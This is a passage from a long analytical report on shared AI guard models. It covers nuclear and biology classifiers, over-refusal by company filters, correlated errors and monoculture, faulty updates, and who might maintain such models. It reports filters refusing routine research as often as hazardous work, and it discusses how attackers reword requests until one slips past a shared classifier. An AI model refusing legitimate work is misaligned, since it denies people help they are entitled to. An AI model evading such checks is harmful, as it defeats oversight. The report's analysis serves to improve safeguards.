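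Anthropic promised to share its "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a blueprint for other developers to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* also presented the plan as a model for other companies. However, copying an approach is much more work than installing a classifier, because each company would need its own arrangement with the NNSA and would have to do its own building and testing.

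The Frontier Model Forum's later publications contain no shared classifier. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* web page commits the Forum to releasing material only after experts have reviewed the risks of publication. Its *Research Update* (January 2026) describes a series of workshops with nuclear security experts. These concentrated on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of facilities, partly because studying weapons development would have required highly classified information. Classifiers come up only in passing, as one of several possible safeguards. Forum members may have shared more in private.

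In March 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology. The article does not report how the review affected the partnership's classifier. A copy already running at Anthropic could keep running without the NNSA's permission, but updating the indicators or checking a new version would be difficult without the agency's help.

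Some critics doubt the classifier was worth building. One is Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety. According to a summary by the institute, she considers Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

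Her argument is strongest for facts that exist only in classified documents and weaker for knowledge that someone can assemble from public sources. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A model that can gather and combine published physics might do something similar without being given any classified information.

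Someone with a working design is still far from having a nuclear bomb. The experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted consider access to nuclear material the main obstacle, so a classifier for conversations probably reduces the overall risk only a little. But the classifier costs little to run and the harm would be enormous, so even a small reduction could justify using it.

### Six guard models on biology tasks

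Biology has fewer official secrets, and public guard models do cover it to some extent. In August 2026 the biology software company LatchBio tested six of them. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes how the company gave each guard model 33 hazardous tasks and 40 routine ones, three times each, and took the majority verdict. These are some of the results:

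| Guard model | Hazardous tasks caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest threshold | 24% | more than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Only Llama Guard 4 flagged hazardous tasks noticeably more often than routine ones, and its accuracy was about 58%. A classifier that flagged nothing would have scored 55%, because 40 of the 73 tasks were routine.

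Llama Guard 4's reasons were also mostly wrong. It cited its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times on routine tasks and 3 times on hazardous ones, apparently counting all three runs of each task. It flagged the hazardous tasks mainly as "code interpreter abuse", and LatchBio suspects that it was reacting to scripts and data files. If so, its 76% recall would not carry over to hazardous requests without such files.

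The routine tasks that most guard models refused tended to name a well-known disease. Five of the six models refused a study of genetically altered mosquitoes for malaria control, and four refused an Ebola diagnostic test. Qwen3Guard classed the mosquito study as sexual content. gpt-oss-safeguard, which had been given a written biosecurity policy, often mentioned the right concept in its reasoning but concluded that the task was harmless in 84% of its attempts at hazardous tasks.

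LatchBio also gave Shieldstral a biosecurity question and tried every possible threshold. When each hazardous task was paired with each routine one, Shieldstral gave the hazardous task the higher score in only 41% of pairs. LatchBio concludes that Shieldstral ranks the tasks backwards, but with so few tasks, random scoring could easily produce 41%. The safer conclusion is that Shieldstral's scores carried no useful information about these hazards, in which case no threshold could help.

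The tasks come from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed for AI agents, which can run software to analyse a file, rather than for guard models. Fourteen subject experts wrote its 107 tasks. The 61 routine tasks are adapted from published research. The 46 hazardous ones describe fictional projects in which the danger lies in attached biological data and the wording reveals little of it. A guard model that only reads text has no tools for analysing such data, so LatchBio's test of six guard models was unusually hard. WildGuard sometimes failed completely on long genetic sequences, repeating the same line over and over. The results don't show how well these guard models handle a plainly worded request for help with a pathogen, which may be what a less expert attacker would send.

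The large AI companies' own defences had a similar problem. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of AI model and agent software from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Most combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones, with refusal rates ranging from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. The companies' filters, which can block a request before the model starts work on it, accounted for most refusals. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks in one setup, and the model itself refused another 4%.

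Systems that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more routine ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters respond to vocabulary rather than to the biology. When asked to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of hazardous tasks, up from 13%. However, the filters had blocked so many requests that few runs were left to judge.

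LatchBio, whose staff helped write the benchmark, sells software to biologists, so it has a commercial interest in showing that filters obstruct legitimate research. But Wintermute and colleagues don't treat every refusal of a routine task as a mistake. Many of these tasks could have harmful uses, and a public chatbot might reasonably decline some that a service for verified scientists should accept.

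### When the training data is secret

The natural way to fix these failures is to train guard models on better examples, but few organisations are allowed to hold examples of the gravest harms. Child abuse images are illegal to possess in most places, and nuclear weapons data is classified. As Phillips discovered, the US government can classify a design even if its author used only public sources. Biological data is mostly legal to hold, but publishing a collection of well-disguised hazards would also show attackers how to disguise them. Wintermute and colleagues have therefore released only two example tasks and keep the full set under restricted access.

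All this makes a strong case for building such a guard model once. A small AI provider is unlikely to persuade a nuclear agency to spend a year testing its model, and repeating that work for every company that asked would be wasteful. Each additional organisation that holds the sensitive examples also increases the risk of a leak.

The same secrecy makes the classifier hard to release. Attackers can search any guard model they download for wordings that it lets through. They might also use a nuclear classifier's scores to work out which details the experts consider most important, which is what the agency wanted to protect. A hosted service reduces that risk but requires every provider to send its users' conversations about nuclear subjects to the operator.

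Synthetic examples are a partial solution because they let Anthropic and the NNSA work together without exchanging secrets or private conversations. The Frontier Model Forum wants to develop nuclear-risk tests that need no classified information. But synthetic examples cover only what their writers think of. Anthropic found real traffic "more complex and surprising" than its test prompts, and a surge in news about a war caused false alarms.

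A restricted benchmark stays a fair test for longer than a public one because developers can't train on prompts they have never seen. But outsiders can't check its labels, and the labels in Young's study show why such checks matter. For the nuclear classifier, the only public results are from a test that its two developers ran themselves. A provider that wanted to rely on such a guard model would need an independent party with lawful access to the sensitive material to test it and publish at least its recall and false positive rate.

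## What happens if many providers rely on the same guard model?

If every AI provider uses the same guard model, its mistakes happen at every provider at once, though sharing the model doesn't necessarily increase the number of mistakes. Researchers call this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which a single disease can then wipe out.

### From computer worms to hiring

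The best-known warning about monoculture in software is from Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms such as Slammer could spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses. (The idea was older: Geer, in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, says that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest probably first used the word "monoculture" in this sense, in 1997.)

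The 2003 report distinguishes redundancy from diversity. A spare computer helps when the first one breaks down by chance, but not against an attack that works on both. Similarly, a second server running the same guard model keeps the check available during a hardware failure, but a prompt that gets past one copy will get past the other. People can post the prompts that work, although prompts don't spread by themselves as worms do.

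A monoculture can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The human evaluators' errors are independent. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

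Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. Each evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows what a firm's new employee is worth on average under the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models. In this model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
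|---|---:|---:|
| Its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 they would get with their own evaluators. The firm that chooses second then has to take the algorithm's second choice, instead of getting a fresh opinion from an independent evaluator.

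Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such an algorithm exists for any level of evaluator accuracy, given two assumptions. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first candidate in a ranking is still better on average than the second candidate. The other is that a firm choosing second does better if its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Both assumptions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every other model. In the Plackett-Luce model, for example, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

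The losses may also be small. In one of the paper's examples, the firms lose about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing freely between shared and private rankings get at least half of the best possible total, provided that each ranking is more likely than not to order any two candidates correctly.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to guard models. A candidate who takes one job is no longer available to the other firm, but a user can send a blocked request to another provider. The theorem therefore isn't evidence that a shared guard model would catch fewer harmful requests. But it does show that a choice that is sensible for each firm can be bad for all of them. A provider picking the most accurate guard model has little reason to consider how many others have picked it.

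### Ten providers and one request

Suppose ten providers each use a guard model that misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. Someone sends the same request to all ten. The table compares ten guard models whose errors are independent with one that all the providers share.

| | Ten independent guard models | One shared guard model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful request passes at one or more providers | 40% | 5% |
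| Harmful request passes at all ten | almost never | 5% |
| Average number of providers where it passes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless request fails at one or more providers | 18% | 2% |
| Harmless request fails at all ten | almost never | 2% |

The 40% is 1 − 0.95^10, the chance that at least one of ten independent guard models misses the request. Sharing one guard model leaves the average number of misses unchanged but concentrates them on fewer requests. If a single answer is enough to do serious harm, as it might be with weapons, a shared guard model protects much better against someone who sends the same words to every provider.

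A person can get around that advantage by rewording the request. If each new wording has its own 5% chance of passing, trying ten wordings at one provider is as likely to succeed as trying one wording at ten independent providers. The first success takes 20 attempts on average, whether or not the providers share a guard model. But a wording that gets past a shared model works at all ten providers, while one that gets past an independent model has only a 5% chance at each of the other nine. Getting past all ten independent models would take nearly 200 attempts on average.

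A shared hosted service can recover some of this loss because its operator sees the failed attempts at every provider and may notice that they are related. If providers run their own copies, no one sees the failed attempts across all of them.

Sharing a guard model can also shut out harmless users. If a nurse's question about overdoses is among the 2%, independent guard models would probably let it through at another provider, but a shared one would block it everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that this common complaint about exclusion fails for hiring because, with a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm may change who is left without work but not how many people are.

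Hedden and Raghavan accept that the complaint is stronger where nothing is scarce. For example, every film jury could give its best-actor prize to the same person. Guard models are closer to film awards than to jobs, because any number of providers can refuse the same nurse. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to soften the effect, because award shows that always agreed would lose viewers. An AI provider could likewise win customers by answering questions that its rivals wrongly refuse, but only if it can adjust or override the shared model's verdict.

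### Two checks at one provider

Shared mistakes also weaken layered checks at a single provider. If two independent guard models each miss 5% of harmful requests, only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) would get past both. Running the same model twice on the same text would still let 5% through, because the second run would normally repeat the first verdict.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checks that read the same input:

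P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both miss rates are 5%, the formula becomes 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%, which gives 0.25% when ρ is 0 and 5% when ρ is 1.

A business could unknowingly pay for the same check twice. If it puts a popular guard model in front of a vendor's AI, and the vendor already uses that model internally with the same settings, the two checks have a correlation of 1 and the second adds no protection.

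### How independent are today's guard models?

Guard models from different companies are often related. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists what several of them are made from:

| Guard model | Base model | Safety training data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 | HH-RLHF and Meta's own data |
| NemotronGuard | Llama 3.1 | Nvidia's safety dataset |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | HH-RLHF and Google's own data |
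| WildGuard | Mistral | WildGuard's own dataset |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | Alibaba's own data |

Meta and Nvidia built guard models from the same base model, and Meta and Google both used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. UniGuard and RouteGuard's specialists are further-trained versions of Qwen3Guard. These overlaps make shared mistakes more likely, but measuring how common those mistakes are requires testing the guard models on the same items.

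The best recent measurement concerns checks on AI agents' actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested four language models as judges, along with a set of fixed rules, on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors had been independent.

That result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. If two guard models had the same correlation and each missed 5% of harmful requests, about 2.3% of harmful requests would get past both, nine times as many as if the models were independent. Under the beta-binomial, a common statistical model of correlated errors, a harmful request sent unchanged to ten providers with guard models this correlated would get past at least one about 16% of the time, compared with 40% for independent guard models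 and 5% for a single shared one.

Yang also expresses the overlap as an equivalent number of independent layers. For two equally accurate judges, this is the logarithm of their joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of their individual miss rate, which here is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Pairs of Claude models equaled 1.2 to 1.3 layers. Using two vendors gained little, since pairing an OpenAI judge with one from DeepSeek gave 1.26 or 1.38 layers, depending on whether referring an action to a person counted as catching it.

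Combining a judge with the fixed rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%, but together they missed 1.3%, about what we would expect if their misses were independent. The result was weaker on another team's collection of risky code, where every check missed most items and the rules' misses were only about halfway to being independent of the judges' misses. Yang's judges were general chat models, and nobody was adapting attacks to them, so the misses of guard models facing a determined attacker may overlap more or less than this.

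Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks on seven safeguards, including a guard model. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but no pair agreed measurably more than two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model did. Some harmful requests were easier to get through than others, whichever safeguard was in place.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much estimates of similarity between models depend on whether they account for item difficulty. Suppose two guard models each miss 1% of easy items and 19% of hard ones, and half the items are hard. Each misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both will miss about 1.8% of all items, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all items. A researcher who ignored difficulty would attribute the difference to similarity between the models.

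Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 exam questions. After they adjusted for question difficulty, most of the apparent correlation between the models disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But this adjustment can also hide a real monoculture. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, questions that all of them got wrong looked like hard questions, so the models appeared independent. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models.

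When a harmful request gets past both of a provider's checks, the remedy depends on the reason. If the two guard models share a quirk from their training data, replacing one of them may help. If the request is hard for any system to recognize as harmful from its text alone, the provider needs a check that uses other information, such as the account's history. Some of Young's requests that got past most of the guard models tested may have been of this second kind.

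Studies of general-purpose models also suggest that models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to overlapping training data, common base models and shared test suites. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 stock-trading scenarios. More capable models behaved more alike, but whether models shared a provider made no significant difference. The study covered only seven models and one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about guard models.

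*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how easily an attacker could exploit weaknesses shared by a group of models. It is based on how many different attacks it takes to compromise a given proportion of the group. A low score means that a few attacks are enough to compromise most of the group. Groups of models trained on the outputs of a common "teacher" model scored lower than the groups they came from.

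### Several guard models behind one interface

A shared service could offer several guard models through one interface and combine their verdicts. If three guard models have the same error rates as before and their errors are independent, the result depends on how many flags it takes to block a request:

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use one guard model | 5% | 2% |
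| Block if any of the three flags it | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Block if at least two flag it | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The majority rule looks best overall, but it depends heavily on the models making independent errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right.

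If a service combines several guard models, choosing ones that differ from each other helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 language models write by testing how well their answers compress together. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. This method needs no labelled examples, but a service that has some should measure directly how often its guard models miss the same items.

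Differences in error rates can also be misleading. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) describes guard models as having complementary strengths when documents are added to a request. OpenAI's gpt-oss models made the fewest errors on harmful requests but the most on harmless ones, while Llama Guard 4 did poorly on harmful requests but was steadier on harmless ones. The gpt-oss models may simply be stricter, in which case changing a threshold might help as much as adding a second guard model.

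An operator could also train several guard models itself. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when models trained on one dataset can avoid failing together. Further training runs may avoid an error that comes from the randomness of training, but every model may miss a rare hazard if the dataset contains no example of it. If a hazard makes up one in 1,000 cases, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no example, and a sample of about 4,600 has a 1% chance. Providers that pool their labelled examples could therefore reduce the number of hazards that all their models miss, even if they then train on the same pool.

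Hedden and Raghavan favour combining many algorithms into one shared algorithm. In their hiring simulations, firms that all used this combination hired better people than firms that each used a different algorithm. That result doesn't cover an attacker looking for a weakness. A wording that gets past a combined guard model still works at every provider that uses that model, so the interface should let providers use different combinations.

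### A shared minimum and local checks

Providers could instead share one guard model as a minimum and add checks of their own. Suppose the shared guard model misses 5% of harmful requests and each provider's local check misses 30%, independently of every other check. Any one provider would then miss 1.5% of harmful requests. But a harmful request sent unchanged to ten such providers would still pass at one or more of them about 4.9% of the time, because if the shared guard model misses it, at least one of the ten local checks will almost certainly miss it too.

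The local checks are more useful after someone finds wording that gets past the shared guard model. That wording would work at about three providers instead of all ten, which limits the damage while the operator prepares a fix.

A local check's standalone accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to a shared guard model. Yang improved the fixed rules enough to cut their misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. Before buying a local check, a provider should test it on harmful requests that the shared guard model has missed. Rules for particular tools or limits on new accounts may catch more of these requests than another language model would. Probes are also promising for providers that run their own models, because Cunningham and colleagues found that probes' errors overlap less with those of external classifiers.

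A provider's own checks can't help a harmless user whom the shared guard model has already blocked. The shared model should therefore block automatically only where providers can accept the same mistake happening everywhere at once, such as for close matches to known abuse images. For other content, it could return a score and let each provider decide whether to block. A harmless user refused by one provider might then get an answer from another, but if every provider kept the default threshold, they would all still wrongly block the same requests.

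### A faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting cyberattacks. The update contained new detection data, and an error in CrowdStrike's validation software had let it through. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

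CrowdStrike let customers stay on an older version of its Falcon program, but that setting didn't cover detection data, which went to everyone at once. The company later began releasing this data in stages and gave customers more control over when they received it.

A shared guard model could fail in a similar way. Even if the model stays the same for months, the operator might change the written policy or the default threshold, and a change that looks minor could affect every provider's next request. If the operator hosts the guard model, recovery should be easier than it was for CrowdStrike's customers, because the operator can restore the old version for everyone from one place. Providers that run their own copies would each have to restore it themselves.

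An operator can limit the damage from a bad update by first running the new version alongside the old one without acting on its flags, then using it for a small share of traffic at a few providers. A surge in false alarms would show up quickly. If the old version flags 0.1% of requests and the new one flags 1%, 10,000 requests would produce about 100 flags instead of 10. A drop in recall is harder to see in ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare, so the operator also has to test each version on known harmful examples before releasing it.

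Staged releases slow down urgent fixes. If a new jailbreak is spreading, the providers scheduled to get the update last stay exposed while the others test it. An operator could release narrow changes, such as blocking one exact wording, to all providers at once and stage everything else.

Providers also need to know which version of the guard model produced each verdict. While Yang was collecting judgements from Claude Opus 5, an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded the model's name. A provider that doesn't log the model's name could mistake a change of guard model for a change in its users' behaviour.

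Staging updates doesn't help if a hosted service goes offline or closes permanently. All its customers would have to choose at the same time between blocking every request and letting requests through unchecked. A provider could instead switch to a second guard model run by someone else, if it had already connected that model and set its threshold.

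## Who would write the rules, maintain the guard models and pay for them?

Google's Perspective API, a widely shared classifier that scores how toxic a piece of text is, will shut down permanently on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen and its own mission is changing. Its closure notice, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, offers customers no direct help in moving to another tool.

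### Nearly ten years of relying on Perspective

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, and large publishers soon used it to moderate comments. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The service was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. AI companies became heavy users too. In an interview summarised by OODA Loop, Perspective's lead engineer, Lucy Vasserman, describes requests to score millions or billions of pieces of text within a day or a week.

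Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to remove toxic text from training data in 29. Using it for both hides its mistakes. Perspective flags African-American English too often, so a developer who filters training data with it removes more of that dialect than of others. If the developer then evaluates the model with Perspective, the scores contain the same error and don't show the loss.

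Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without version numbers or a change log. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on one benchmark changed. An AI provider that blocked similar text at a fixed threshold would have flagged about half as much of it without changing its settings.

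*Bye Bye Perspective API* is a position paper, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge in it that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about its classifier than its competitors did about theirs. Customers also had at least ten months' notice of the closure. Perspective served as common infrastructure for almost a decade, longer than any of today's guard models for AI has existed. But a single company could shut it down, and nobody else can run it without the weights. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Google to release the models and the instructions it gave its labellers. They have also saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can compare later tools with it.

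### The work after release

A guard model's maintainer has to keep finding new examples, because slang, slurs and jailbreaks change. AI providers usually see new ones first, so they would have to send in samples. People then have to label the samples under instructions that match the published policy. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but its labellers could mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone. As a result, its toxicity classifier, Perspective, learned a broader rule than the published one.

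A retrained guard model can score old content differently, so the maintainer needs to number each version, describe what changed, and keep the old version available while providers compare the two on their own traffic. Contributors to EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open tool for testing language models, similarly raise a test's version number whenever they make a change that would break comparison with earlier results. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI's free moderation service because the model can change behind the constant name "omni-moderation-latest".

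Each new version also needs testing by language and user group. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A website using 0.7, a common threshold in research, would have blocked the English insult and published the Hindi one. An average across all languages could easily hide this difference. Hartmann and colleagues want auditors who are independent of the maintainer, and want the maintainer to publish the findings and the repairs.

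Appeals can feed into the same process. When a provider overturns a wrong verdict, it could report the case to the maintainer, whose staff would look for similar reports from other providers. If several hospitals' chatbots had blocked questions about overdoses, the maintainer could add such questions to the training data and to the tests that every later version must pass. A single odd case might not justify retraining, but it would still be worth keeping as a test.

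All this needs funding every year, and grants tend to end while the infrastructure is still needed. Hartmann and colleagues recommend spreading the funding over several institutions, so that losing one would slow maintenance rather than stop it. They don't estimate the cost. For a hosted service, computing alone could cost about $15 million a year, at an assumed price of $2 per processor per hour. If each request occupied an eight-processor machine for the 0.019 seconds that *Safety Through Reasoning* measured, Perspective's peak traffic would need 9.5 million seconds of computing a day, or 110 such machines running day and night. A maintainer that only publishes weights avoids this bill, because each provider pays for its own computing.

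### Who might take the job?

Individual companies have done most of this work so far. Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral have all trained guard models, and the largest of them can easily afford to continue. They can also lose interest, as Google did with Perspective. Open weights reduce this risk. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a permanent resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That is true of the copies people have downloaded, but the licence doesn't oblige OpenAI to train a successor. A guard model that nobody updates will still run in five years, but it will probably catch a smaller share of the attacks in use by then.

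ROOST is the closest thing to a neutral maintainer. The non-profit started in February 2025 with backing from Eric Schmidt, Discord, OpenAI, Google, Roblox and several foundations, according to its launch statement, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025). It offers Coop, a tool for reviewing abuse material, and runs the ROOST Model Community, where people who use open safety models can exchange advice and policies. ROOST also tested gpt-oss-safeguard and helped OpenAI release it, which shows that it can distribute and support a guard model but not that it can retrain one.

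The Frontier Model Forum has mostly produced guidance and research grants. Its most relevant work is a March 2025 agreement among members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both harmless and harmful uses, along with datasets for evaluating the answers. A maintainer could use this material to train and test a shared guard model. But a company can join the Forum only if it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which excludes the small providers that most need a shared safeguard. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

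Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare, Hugging Face and IBM, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that it had more than 120 members a week later, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. Members have contributed code, including Microsoft's PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and a Red Hat project that connects written policies to controls on running software. The Alliance has also proposed a confidential channel for reporting security incidents and near misses involving AI agents, and would analyse the reports to identify controls that keep failing. That would help whoever maintains a guard model for agents, but the Alliance focuses on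 security and has shown less interest in what chatbots say to people.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). OpenAI publicly confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but the companies have not set out what enforcement powers it would have, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

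According to a Chinese summary of the plan, 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners disagree about whether it should run tests itself. They don't expect to assess Meta or most developers of open models at first, and some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier for those developers. The reported plan doesn't include maintaining a guard model, but the authority could still help, for example by setting a test that every shared guard model has to pass and accrediting the people who run it.

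The organisations also differ in money and control:

| Organisation | Known funding | Who controls it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROOST | More than $27 million for its first four years | A board whose chair, at launch, was Discord's chief legal officer | Free tools and a community for open guard models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025 | A board of executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Guidance, grants and private exchange of information |
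| Open Secure AI Alliance | No total reported | Its members, with Nvidia in the lead | Members' security tools and a proposed reporting channel |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | No total reported | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, during planning | Planned standards and accreditation |

The Frontier Model Forum's figures come from its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum also manages a separate $12 million research fund, which has paid for projects including a 322-question test of AI models' knowledge of virology. ROOST has just under $7 million a year, less than half the computing bill estimated above. That could pay for a team to maintain model weights that others run, but not for a free hosted service as busy as Perspective was. ROOST also depends partly on OpenAI and Google, whose models a shared guard model would check. Hartmann and colleagues would want a tool to be more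 independent of the companies it evaluates.

### What governments could contribute

Governments have knowledge that none of these organisations can buy. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that information about who is seeking dangerous capabilities, and how, remains highly classified. Companies and agencies already have some channels for sharing information about cyberattacks, but no established ones for biological threats. Hersman supports a "fusion center" where the US government and AI companies would exchange such information. Such a centre could give a maintainer warning signs and check the finished classifier, as the NNSA did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

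Trust is a problem. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models over a jailbreak the company considered narrow. Access returned only after the two sides reached an agreement at the end of the month. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along.

The government doesn't seem eager to run safeguards itself either. Stan reports that the three companies behind the planned standards authority first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). At the end of September, six companies, including Meta, signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball calls this a self-regulatory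 approach in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

For now, then, a company would probably have to train a shared guard model and hand it to someone else to maintain. Meta did something similar with Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, which it started and then transferred in 2022 to MLCommons, a non-profit whose safety group includes companies, academics and civil society organisations. Hartmann and colleagues cite MLCommons as evidence that the right kind of governance already exists. A guard model would be harder to take over than a benchmark, because it needs retraining and its users depend on it for every request.

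### Whose list of harms?

Whoever trains a guard model with a fixed taxonomy has to decide what belongs in it. MLCommons maintains a list for its safety benchmark, AILuminate, and several companies have their own:

| Taxonomy | Number of categories | Some of the categories |
|---|---:|---|
| MLCommons AILuminate | 12 | Defamation, intellectual property, specialised advice |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13 | Threatening harassment, instructions for self-harm |
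| Llama Guard 3 | 14 | Elections, code interpreter abuse |
| Nvidia's Nemotron | 23 | Profanity, "immoral/unethical", "needs caution" |

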